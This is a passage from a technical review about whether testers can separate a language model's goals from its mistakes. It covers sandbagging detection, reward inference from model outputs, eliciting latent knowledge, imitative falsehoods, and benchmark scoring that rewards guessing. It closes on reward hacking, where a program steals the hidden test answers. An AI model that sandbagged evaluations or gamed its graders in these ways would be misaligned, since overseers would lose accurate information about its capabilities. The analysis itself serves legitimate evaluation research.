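Sampling does help against a clumsier sandbagger. Suppose the sandbagging hypothesis predicted a correct answer only 5% of the time, and four of the first twenty answers are correct. Counting each answer only as right or wrong, the evidence favours inability by a factor of

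$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.05}\right)^{4}\left(\frac{0.80}{0.95}\right)^{16}\approx 16$$

The probability of this kind of sandbagging then falls from 10% to about 0.7%.

How much testers can learn this way depends on how well a model can imitate a weaker one. The prompts in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) told models to perform at the level of a less intelligent model and to get many or most of the questions wrong. If a model imitated the weaker one perfectly, the tester's odds in favor of inability would stay at nine to one, because the answers would give the tester no reason to change the original probability of 0.9.

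### Recording a mistake as a preference

A formula from the training of language models converts any such policy into a reward function, which makes it easy to mistake an error for an aim. Developers often fine-tune a model to produce answers that human raters prefer, while penalising it for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, called the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The strength of the penalty is $\beta$. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

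$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into the expression above gives

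$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}$$

The policy has no influence on the first term, and the remaining sum is again a divergence, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^{*}$. For a policy that has reached this maximum, taking logarithms gives the identity that Rafailov and colleagues use:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

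The last term depends only on the prompt, so it can't affect how answers to that prompt compare. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a term, and prove that both lead to the same trained policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found the same ambiguity, with one undetermined number for each state.

If the reference policy gives each option in the chemistry question a probability of 0.25, the identity scores C at $\beta\log(0.6/0.25)\approx0.88\beta$, B at $\beta\log(0.2/0.25)\approx-0.22\beta$, and A and D at about $-0.92\beta$ each, leaving out the prompt-only term. By these scores, the model prefers C to B, the correct answer, by $1.10\beta$. But a model whose objective was to answer correctly would produce the same scores if it got the chemistry wrong. The identity assumes that the policy is already optimal for the reward, so it treats the mistake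 as a preference.

The result also depends heavily on the reference policy, because the identity measures how the probabilities changed between two versions of the model. If the earlier version had answered C with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, B would score $+0.69\beta$, C would score $-0.15\beta$, and A and D would score zero. The identity would then show a preference for B, the correct answer, even though the model's current answers are the same.

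Rafailov and colleagues use $r$ to represent the preferences of human raters, and they fit it to the raters' choices between pairs of answers. They do not use the identity to infer a model's objective, and it is a mistake to treat an arbitrary model's log-ratios as a record of that model's own objective.

The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) go further in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treating the logits themselves as utilities, up to a choice of scale and a term that depends only on the prompt. At a temperature of 1, the logit for C would exceed the logit for B by $\log 3$, or about 1.10. They apply their method to choices between investments that differ in risk and return, where they argue that preference has to settle the trade-off because no choice is correct in the abstract. The chemistry question does have a correct answer, so the same gap in logits could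 just as well come from ignorance.

### The summary without its caveat

The same problem arises with the doctor's summaries. Suppose 70% of the model's summaries of a trial leave out the caveat that it ran for only six months, and 30% include it. The model may be trying to please the reader, it may be misjudging which qualification matters, or it may be trying to hide the trial's weakness and sometimes failing. A planner with no aim at all could also produce these percentages. If the reference policy produces both kinds of summary equally often, the log-ratio identity gives a preference of $0.85\beta$ for leaving the caveat out.

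That calculation assumes that the summaries have already been sorted into groups, such as "with the caveat" and "without the caveat", a step the chemistry question didn't need. Sorting is necessary because a tester will almost never see the same summary twice. If a summary has 100 tokens and each had a probability of one half, the whole summary had a probability of about $10^{-30}$. But deciding that the six-month limit is the main caveat requires a judge's standard, so the description of the policy depends on that standard before anyone has tried to explain the policy.

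An observer who can read the token probabilities can avoid the sorting, because the log-ratio of a whole summary is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. But this sum combines differences in style with differences in content. If each of 100 tokens is only 1% more likely than under the reference policy, the summary scores about $1.00\beta$, which is more than C scored on the chemistry question. A slight preference for smooth phrasing can therefore add as much to the score as a decisive omission. There may also be no single token at which the model left out the caveat, since the caveat could have gone into almost any sentence.

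### Evidence inside the policy

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including the answers to prompts that nobody has tried, so it still applies however many more questions a tester asks. A tester may tell the model that it isn't being tested, promise it something for a high score or ask whether it did its best, but these are all prompts, and the policy includes the model's answers to them.

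Suppose the chemistry prompt included a warning that high scorers face restrictions, and removing the warning raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.9. Most people would conclude that the model had been holding back, but the warning might instead have changed what the model believed about the chemistry. Prompts can apparently change a model's beliefs in some cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes telling Gemini, a Google model, that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to this under most questioning, and the paper concludes that the prompt had probably changed its belief about its identity, partly because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. It is much harder to believe that a warning about restrictions could make a model forget chemistry. But that judgement depends on the tester's assumptions about how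 beliefs change, which are normative assumptions of the kind the theorem requires.

Asking the model directly has a related problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider training a model to report its beliefs honestly about things its developers can't observe. Their example is a model that reads weather reports giving the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can mark its answers about these measurements, but they can't check whether the sun was shining. Training may produce a model that reports its best guess, or one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. Both models get full marks as long as the evaluators are always right during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if feedback depends only on the model's behaviour, no training method is guaranteed to produce an honest model.

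Their result concerns training rather than the interpretation of a finished model, and it rules out only certainty that training will produce an honest model, so training may still do so much of the time. The tester faces a similar difficulty, though, because an incapable model would truthfully say it had tried its best, and a sandbagging model that gives whatever reply the tester will accept would falsely say the same.

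Some evidence that seems to come from inside the model is also part of the policy. Reading logits requires access to the model's computations, but at a temperature of 1 a logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant, so it adds nothing to the policy. Changing the temperature adds nothing either. For a one-token answer, halving the temperature from 1 squares and rescales the probabilities, so an observer can predict that C will rise to about 86% and B will fall to about 10%.

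Further prompts can still be useful. Real testers know only a small part of the policy, and a model that holds back only during tests must behave differently elsewhere. Finding such a difference can rule out every account that predicted the same answers in both places. Accounts based on beliefs can also be useful without being unique. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found that this approach describes highly capable models well. But a good prediction isn't evidence for one account over another that makes the same prediction.

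### Evidence outside the policy

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a hypothetical model that consists only of an enormous table of stored responses. If someone filled such a table with a neural network's answer probabilities, the two would respond to every prompt with the same probabilities. But changing one entry in the table would affect the answer to only one prompt, while changing the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could affect its answers to many. The policy, meaning the probability of each answer to each prompt, therefore doesn't determine what effect changing the weights would have.

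The policy also leaves out the effect of retraining, because it describes what a model does now, not what it would do after training on twenty corrected answers. A model that already knows the chemistry might improve across the whole subject, while one that doesn't would have to learn topic by topic. The policy also excludes the model's training history and its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. The training history would supply, for example, the true reference policy for the log-ratio identity, which can't be determined from the model's present answers.

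A difference that never shows up in any answer to any prompt still matters if anyone alters the model. Suppose a model knows how to make a chemical weapon but gives a wrong answer to every prompt about it. The model is no help to a user, but someone who obtained its weights could fine-tune it and perhaps recover the knowledge with little effort. A model that never had the knowledge would not pose that danger.

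Outside evidence can thus separate models that no prompt could, but identifying the goal still requires an assumption. Suppose a researcher finds a signal in the network's activations that picks out the correct option on a thousand questions. On the chemistry question it picks out B, while the model mostly answers C. The signal may be the model's belief about the correct answer, which its goal leads it to withhold. Or the signal may represent only the option a textbook would give, and a faulty later step may fail to pass it on, in which case answering C is a capability error. To decide between these explanations, the researcher has to assume which part of the network counts as the belief, which counts as the goal and which is broken.

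The reason is the same as in the original theorem. Even if an observer records every activation and output, a planner and a reward function only have to reproduce that record, and nothing in it is labeled "goal". Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about Alice's poker program, where the reader has to trust the variable names. They do not prove it for a language model's activations, so that extension is an inference from their theorem.

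There is some evidence that information can be readable in a network without having much effect on what the network does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied a model moving through a simple grid world described in text, where the researchers knew the best action in every state. They estimated the model's beliefs from its activations and its own reports, and its preferences from its behaviour. They then edited its written reasoning and its hidden representations to see which edits changed its actions. Editing the hidden representations was much less effective than editing the written reasoning, even though the information in those representations was easy to read. A researcher who had labelled them "the model's beliefs" would have overestimated their part in its decisions.

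A language model's goal may also not correspond to any single part of the network. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses interpretationism, the philosophical view that whether an agent has a belief or an intention depends on whether attributing it makes good sense of the agent's behaviour. On this view, the belief or intention needs no particular counterpart inside the agent, so a researcher could map the whole network correctly and still not find a component that is the goal.

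Retraining doesn't require anyone to label a component, but it also needs an assumption. Suppose training on twenty corrected answers raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.9 and also raises the model's scores on other chemistry questions. To conclude that the model already knew the chemistry, the tester has to assume that twenty answers were too few to teach it.

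## Reward functions inferred from a model's outputs

Behaviour alone can't determine a goal without an assumption about the planner, so one response is to state that assumption explicitly and see which goals fit the behaviour. Several researchers have done this with language models by assuming a simple rule for how rewards turn into text, then using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward function.

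### From paired outputs to a reward

The method compares a base model with a version tuned by reinforcement learning. Both models continue the same prompts, and the researchers treat the tuned model's text, $o^+$, as preferred and the base model's text, $o^-$, as rejected. Neither model compares the two texts, so the "preference" is an interpretation of what training changed.

A fixed network then converts each text into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(o)$, which are often averages of the base model's own activations. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $R_\theta(o)=\theta^\top\phi(o)$. This limits which objectives the method can find. For example, a reward that scores only the output can't express faithfulness to a clinical trial described in the prompt.

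The final ingredient is the choice rule. A common one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(o^+\succ o^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(R_\theta(o^+)-R_\theta(o^-))}}$$

The researchers fix the temperature parameter $\alpha$ in advance. If $\alpha$ is 1, a text whose reward is 2 points higher wins 88% of the time, and two texts with equal rewards each win half the time. The rule is a planner that allows only random mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in reward grows, so it cannot account for a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

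### Recovering a detoxification reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used a known reward to train the models to write less toxic text, then tried to recover that reward from the outputs. For this they used a max-margin method rather than Bradley–Terry. The max-margin method looks for a reward that scores the tuned model's texts well above the base model's.

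The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. The researchers also used these rewards to train the models again. The smaller model's rate of toxic continuations fell from 12.38% to 6.15%, compared with 6.71% under the original reward. The larger model's rate fell from 23.65% to 22.29%, compared with 22.16% under the original reward. The larger model's close match is weaker evidence because neither reward changed that model much.

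Joselowitz and colleagues' training produced many candidate rewards. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some punished toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength, because a developer can pick the reward that suits a task. But an auditor who wants to know what an existing model aims at still can't tell which reward describes its objective.

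Their failed runs are more relevant to separating a model's objective from its capability errors. When the original detoxification had failed, the reward recovered from the smaller model was only about 50% accurate, and training with it raised toxicity to 16.51%. The researchers suggest that the method can therefore be used to diagnose faulty training. But a model that aimed to produce clean text and couldn't would give the same kind of data, and the method would infer that it had no preference for clean text.

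### A distribution over rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) replaces the single recovered reward with a probability distribution over rewards. Bou, Patel and colleagues start with a prior that gives every feature weight a normal distribution centred on zero. They combine it with the Bradley–Terry likelihood to get a posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. They approximate this posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight. If the posterior is wide, many different rewards fit the outputs.

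Bou and colleagues tested this mainly on detoxified models with up to 8 billion parameters, using continuations of about 20 tokens. They split the pairs into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which falls as the range of plausible rewards narrows. For a model with about a billion parameters, it was −196 with a single round and −897 with five. The share of pairs that the fitted reward ranked correctly hardly changed, from 0.760 to 0.752. They conclude that sequential updating makes the reward more identifiable even when it doesn't improve the fit.

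The drop of 701 reflects a modest change in each weight, because volume multiplies across features. With 2,000 features, the standard deviation of each weight would have shrunk by about 16% on average. Splitting the data into rounds can't add information, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive in one batch or five. Any difference must come from additional data or from the approximation.

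Their policy-level check is better evidence. They trained the base model on the average inferred reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward, a toxicity classifier. The reward from the first round taught the model to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds kept the text coherent and reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did. The later rewards had therefore captured much of what detoxification changed. But an auditor of an unfamiliar model could not make this comparison, because it requires the true reward.

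### How the posterior can narrow around the wrong reward

Bou and colleagues write that an expanding posterior would flag conflicting data or a misspecified reward. But in their set-up, a fully converged posterior cannot expand. For a single weight, let $x_i$ be the difference in the feature between the two texts in pair $i$, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that the tuned model's text wins. Setting the derivative of their fitting objective to zero gives the variance after round $k$:

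$$\frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{k-1}^2}+\alpha^2\sum_i x_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so adding pairs can only lower the variance or leave it the same. This holds even if someone swaps the "preferred" and "rejected" labels at random, since squaring $x_i$ removes its sign. The posterior therefore narrows because there are more pairs, whether or not the choice rule is right.

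The doctor's summaries show how this can go wrong. Suppose each pair contains one summary that keeps the main caveat, the six-month limit, and one that keeps a routine detail instead, such as the number of clinics. The tuned model's objective assigns a reward of +2 to keeping the main caveat. But a systematic skill error makes the model mistake the routine detail for the main caveat 76% of the time. Its own summary therefore keeps the six-month limit in about 30% of pairs ($0.24\times0.88+0.76\times0.12\approx0.30$).

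An auditor who assumes Bradley–Terry with $\alpha=1$, and starts from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, would get these results:

| Pairs | Inferred reward for keeping the limit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.81 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | −0.84 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | −0.85 | 0.02 |

The auditor becomes increasingly certain that the model's objective favors omitting the caveat. A second auditor, who knows about the 76% confusion and includes it in the choice rule, would infer a reward of about +2.0 from the same 10,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Both posteriors are narrow, but the auditors disagree about whether the objective favors including the caveat. More pairs of this kind would make both auditors more confident without bringing their estimates closer together.

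Retraining wouldn't expose the first auditor's mistake either. A base model trained on the negative reward would learn to drop the caveat, as the tuned model does, and the auditor would probably take the match as confirmation.

Bou and colleagues also use the posterior's uncertainty to find text on which the inferred reward is unreliable. They inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tested how well different signals identified the affected outputs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The variance of the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, while an ordinary toxicity score stayed close to chance. The variance is useful for spotting unfamiliar text. Its correlation with a text's distance from the training data was 0.989, though the formula for a linear reward would largely produce this correlation anyway. The summaries in the example are all familiar text, so the variance would not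 flag them.

### Failure-aware inference

Adding constraints can also reduce ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs that the fitted reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. These "failures" are the reward model's, not those of the language model under study. The method adds a second set of weights to correct them and requires a wider margin on those pairs than on the rest.

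The paper proves that requiring a larger margin shrinks the set of rewards that fit, because every reward that separates a pair by 2 points also separates it by 1, but not the other way round. A mistaken constraint would also shrink the set. For example, if the tuned model left out a caveat by accident, a reward that favours caveats would count as ranking that pair wrongly, and the method would push the reward harder towards fitting the accident.

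The researchers tested the method on a detoxified model with 410 million parameters, where they knew the true reward. They measured how far each recovered reward was from it using STARC, a distance that ignores differences in scale and starting point. Lower is better for STARC, while higher is better for F1, a measure of how well the reward classifies toxic text:

| Method | F1 | STARC |
|---|---|---|
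| Standard max-margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard max-entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware max-margin, no labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware max-entropy, no labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Failure-aware max-margin, with toxicity labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware max-entropy, with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

Patel and colleagues' own figures show that, without labels, the method classified text better than the standard methods but ended up further from the true reward, although they write that this version came closest. The method came closer only when the researchers supplied labels marking which texts were toxic. Those labels come from outside the model's behaviour and specify what counts as a mistake, which makes them a normative assumption.

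The method may still be useful for detoxification. In a separate test, training a model on a failure-aware reward cut toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the true reward. But a reward can make a model less toxic without being the one used to train the original model.

### How wrong the choice rule can be

No choice rule will describe a real agent exactly, so it matters how much error in the rule the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse this for the standard rules in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inference that assumes the agent always acts optimally tolerates no error, while inference that assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, tolerates some. The inferred reward stays close to the true one only if the assumed rule would produce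 the agent's actual behaviour for some reward close to the true one.

By this test, a wrong temperature does little harm. Doubling $\alpha$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, which leaves the order of the rewards unchanged. Fixing $\alpha$ in advance is therefore one of the safer assumptions in these audits, apart from the influence of the prior. The model that confuses caveats fails the test badly, because its behaviour would fit Bradley–Terry only if the reward had the opposite sign.

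Skalse and Abate prove that small departures from the rule can cause large errors in the inferred reward function. Under any continuous choice rule, some reward functions that are as different as possible lead to almost identical behaviour. For example, under Bradley–Terry, a model picks answer B over C 50.25% of the time if its reward for B is 0.01 higher, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower, so a deviation of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

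They note that the proof shows a problem only for agents that are nearly indifferent, and that an observer may have good reason to exclude those agents. A small deviation is less worrying when a model has a strong preference. But the error in the summaries example was large, and it could not average out because it was consistent.

Their results are worse for behaviour that unfolds over many steps. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how actions change the environment, or how much the agent discounts future rewards, the standard rules can't guarantee an error below 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1. At that distance, the two rewards are almost unrelated. Bou and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each continuation as a single action, but someone auditing a model that uses tools over a long task would have to deal with it.

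One response to ambiguity is to act cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect all the rewards consistent with the evidence, then choose the option whose worst result across that set is least bad. They can also calculate how bad that result is, so the user can judge whether the evidence is good enough for the purpose. But the guarantee holds only if the set contains the true reward. The first auditor's set, clustered around −0.85, would leave out the true value of +2.

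### Learning the planner as well

If a wrong choice rule causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to learn the rule from data too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents that moved around a grid. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned, then used it to infer the agents' rewards.

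Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observers can't infer both an agent's reward function and how it plans from its behavior without further assumptions. Shah et al. (2019) therefore looked for a small set of assumptions that might be enough. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This prevents an observer from inventing a new planner for every situation, but the behavior would still fit if the signs of both the planner and the reward were reversed. They therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its reward on some tasks.

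Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and the accuracy lost to that approximation was much greater than the gain. They found the problem very difficult even when the rewards on some tasks were known, and they recommend combining learning with what people already know about human biases.

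Each of their assumptions has a counterpart for language models. Assuming that a model is close to optimal would rule out the explanation that it aims at wrong answers and keeps making mistakes, but it would also mislead an observer about the model that confuses caveats, which is far from optimal at its own objective. To satisfy the assumption that the reward is known on some tasks, a tester might use simple questions that the model has no apparent reason to get wrong. The tester could measure the model's errors on these questions and use the results to account for errors on harder ones, but only by assuming that the errors arise in the same way on both. That assumption would be false for a model that holds back only on dangerous topics.

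A known bias can make a reward function easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two prizes is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the prizes. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger prize, so an observer who already knows the person is optimistic can tell which prize is larger.

### Coherent choices

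A different approach tests whether a model's choices fit any objective at all. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes doing this with theorems from economics and decision theory. Each theorem gives the exact conditions under which some well-defined set of beliefs or preferences could account for a set of answers. The tests need no answer key because they only compare the model's answers with one another.

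One test of consistency looks at a model's probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, and accepts bets at those odds, it will pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns 1, losing 0.10 whatever the weather. Another test looks at spending. If a model buys basket A when it could have afforded B, and later buys B when A would have been cheaper, no ordinary utility function accounts for both purchases. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of spending problems, and that its average consistency score was above 0.997 out of 1.

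A perfect coherence score would not reveal the model's objective. Andrews stresses that coherence does not restrict which objective explains the behaviour, and that a fully coherent model could have terrible beliefs and preferences. On the chemistry question, a model that reported the probabilities from the false-belief account would be perfectly coherent because they add up to 100%, whether it believed them or had made them up to hide that it knew the answer was B.

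A failed test is more informative. If no single utility function fits a model's purchases, at least one purchase is a mistake under any fixed objective of that kind, though the test doesn't show which one. The objective may also have changed between questions, so Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role throughout each batch.

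## Wrong answers that training rewarded

Developers know how they trained a model, so they can use its training history as well as its outputs as evidence about its objective. If the training signal favoured a wrong answer, the model may be doing what it learned to do when it gives that answer. The theorem about behaviour doesn't rule out this evidence, because training history isn't part of the policy.

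*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contrasts two false answers from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14812. The product is 152,643, and there is no reason for 14812 to be common in the training text, so this looks like a capability error. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck. People often write that, and training rewarded GPT-3 for predicting what people write. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer with a high probability under the training distribution.

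### Bugs that follow bugs

A model that learned to imitate its training data should follow buggy code with more buggy code, no matter how well it can program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this on Codex, a family of models that OpenAI fine-tuned on Python code from the code-sharing site GitHub.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested Codex on 158 small programming problems, each with a description and a set of automatic tests. The prompts began with three other problems and their solutions. In one version those solutions were correct, and in another they contained subtle bugs, such as counting one step too far. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

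Chen and colleagues took the growing gap as a sign that the problem would get worse as models improved. The trend is limited evidence for this, because small models solve fewer problems to begin with, so their success rates have less room to fall. In the paper's main test, which had no examples in the prompt, Codex solved 13.2% of problems at the first attempt with 300 million parameters and 28.8% with 12 billion. If buggy examples halved every model's success rate, the gap in percentage points would be about twice as large for the bigger model.

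The drop could also have been a capability error. Buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that the model can't write good code after seeing them. Chen and colleagues thought this probably didn't matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for bugs that models had learned in training, without deliberately putting any in the prompt. They collected 546 bugs from real Java projects, gave seven models the code before each buggy line, and asked them to continue. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. The gap may only mean that these lines are harder, since a programmer had already got them wrong. It is more telling that 44.44% of the models' bugs, and 82.61% of GPT-4o's, were identical to the historical ones. In one case,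 a programmer who needed data from two objects, p1 and p2, had written p1 both times, and GPT-3.5 did the same. The model may have learned that bug from published code, or it may be prone to the same slip as the programmer.

### A test that presupposes a measure of ability

Chen and colleagues turned their experiment into a test for misalignment. They call a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of both outputting A and distinguishing cases where the user wants A from cases where the user wants B. They count a model as capable of a task if prompting, a little fine-tuning or some change to its internals can bring out an ability it already has, or if it succeeds at another task that requires this one.

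Codex wrote better code when the examples in its prompt were correct, which showed that it was able to. The second condition was that Codex could tell when the user wanted correct code. For this, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. The paper concluded that Codex was misaligned.

The test is therefore circular in the same way as the definition of sandbagging, because a tester can call a wrong chemistry answer misaligned only if they already know that the model can produce the right one. If every attempt to elicit the right answer fails, the test is inconclusive. Codex was an easy case because a different prompt revealed the ability.

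The definition also omits the model's objective. Suppose a model has the chemistry knowledge it needs and its objective is to answer correctly, but by chance it picks a wrong answer in one sample out of twenty. Each wrong answer is a capability error, yet the model meets both of the definition's conditions every time it gives one.

Whether a failure looks like a capability error also depends on how the tester describes the task. *CodeWalk* (2026) gave newer models buggy programs to repair, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug when each appeared alone. When the same bugs shared a file, its success rate fell to 78.6%. The drop is more plausibly a capability error than a choice, because an edit that fixes one bug can disturb the code around another. A tester who treated the task as a set of separate repairs might instead conclude that the model chose to leave some bugs in, since it could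 fix each one alone. These results show that a current model can repair isolated bugs on request, but not whether it would add bugs of its own when continuing a buggy file.

### Common falsehoods

Lin and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family, as one would expect if they were better at learning what people say.

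Part of this decline might have come from larger models giving fuller answers. Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a false claim as truthful, including "No comment". On the mirror question, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer the question. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't score well by being evasive.

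Another problem was that Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so they may have collected questions that this model got wrong for reasons unrelated to imitation, such as odd wording. But the trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a family of models they had not used to select questions, and paraphrasing the questions made little difference. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. If the sentence structure had been causing the errors, many of the edited questions should have caused them too. They accept that these checks can't exclude a weakness related to the meaning of the questions.

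Newer models do better. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions gave answers that were both true and informative 61.1% of the time, compared with 21% for the best GPT-3 model. Larger models don't always score worse. In *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored about 46%, 57% and 56% on the multiple-choice version.

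Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that training after pretraining reduces common misconceptions. This supports the imitation account, because the misconceptions became rarer once developers stopped rewarding prediction alone. But newer models also know more, so the change of objective can't explain all of the improvement.

Some researchers define errors relative to the training text. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework in which a fact is any statement that the training distribution can produce. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, whether or not the statement is true.

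### Guesses that earn points

Prediction leads to some false answers even if every training document is accurate. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a similar share of the birthdays a model might be asked for probably don't appear at all. For a missing birthday, the best prediction spreads probability over the whole calendar, and a date sampled from it will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then be a poor predictor of text.

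Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but common scoring rules discourage this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect to score

$$p-(1-p)\,c$$

for answering. If $p$ is 0.2 and errors cost nothing, a guess is worth 0.2 points. Over 100 such questions, guessing earns about 20 points and admitting ignorance earns none. With a penalty of 1 point, a guess is worth $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, so guessing loses about 60 points over the same questions. The two strategies tie at a penalty of a quarter of a point.

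Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$, so that answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than $t$ confident. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and the guess with a 20% chance of being right would have an expected score of −2.2 points. The penalty is printed as 2 in the paper, which doesn't match the formula.

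A wrong guess of this kind can be read as both a capability error and a result of the model's objective. The model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, but it could have said so, and the scoring favoured a guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

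In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Benchmarks score finished models, so this scoring affects training only if developers train models to do well on them. Guessing is mathematically the best strategy under this scoring, but a given model may not have learned it.

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. One from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, awards 1 point for a correct answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero. On a later version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leader scores 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 and answers 68% of questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude answers about 22% wrongly and declines about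 10%, so when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three. Some of these wrong answers may be sincere mistakes, since a model can be confident and wrong.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Automatic scorers can have flaws too. If a checker only runs a program against hidden tests, a program that steals the expected answers scores as well as one that solves the problem, so training on those scores can reward stealing.

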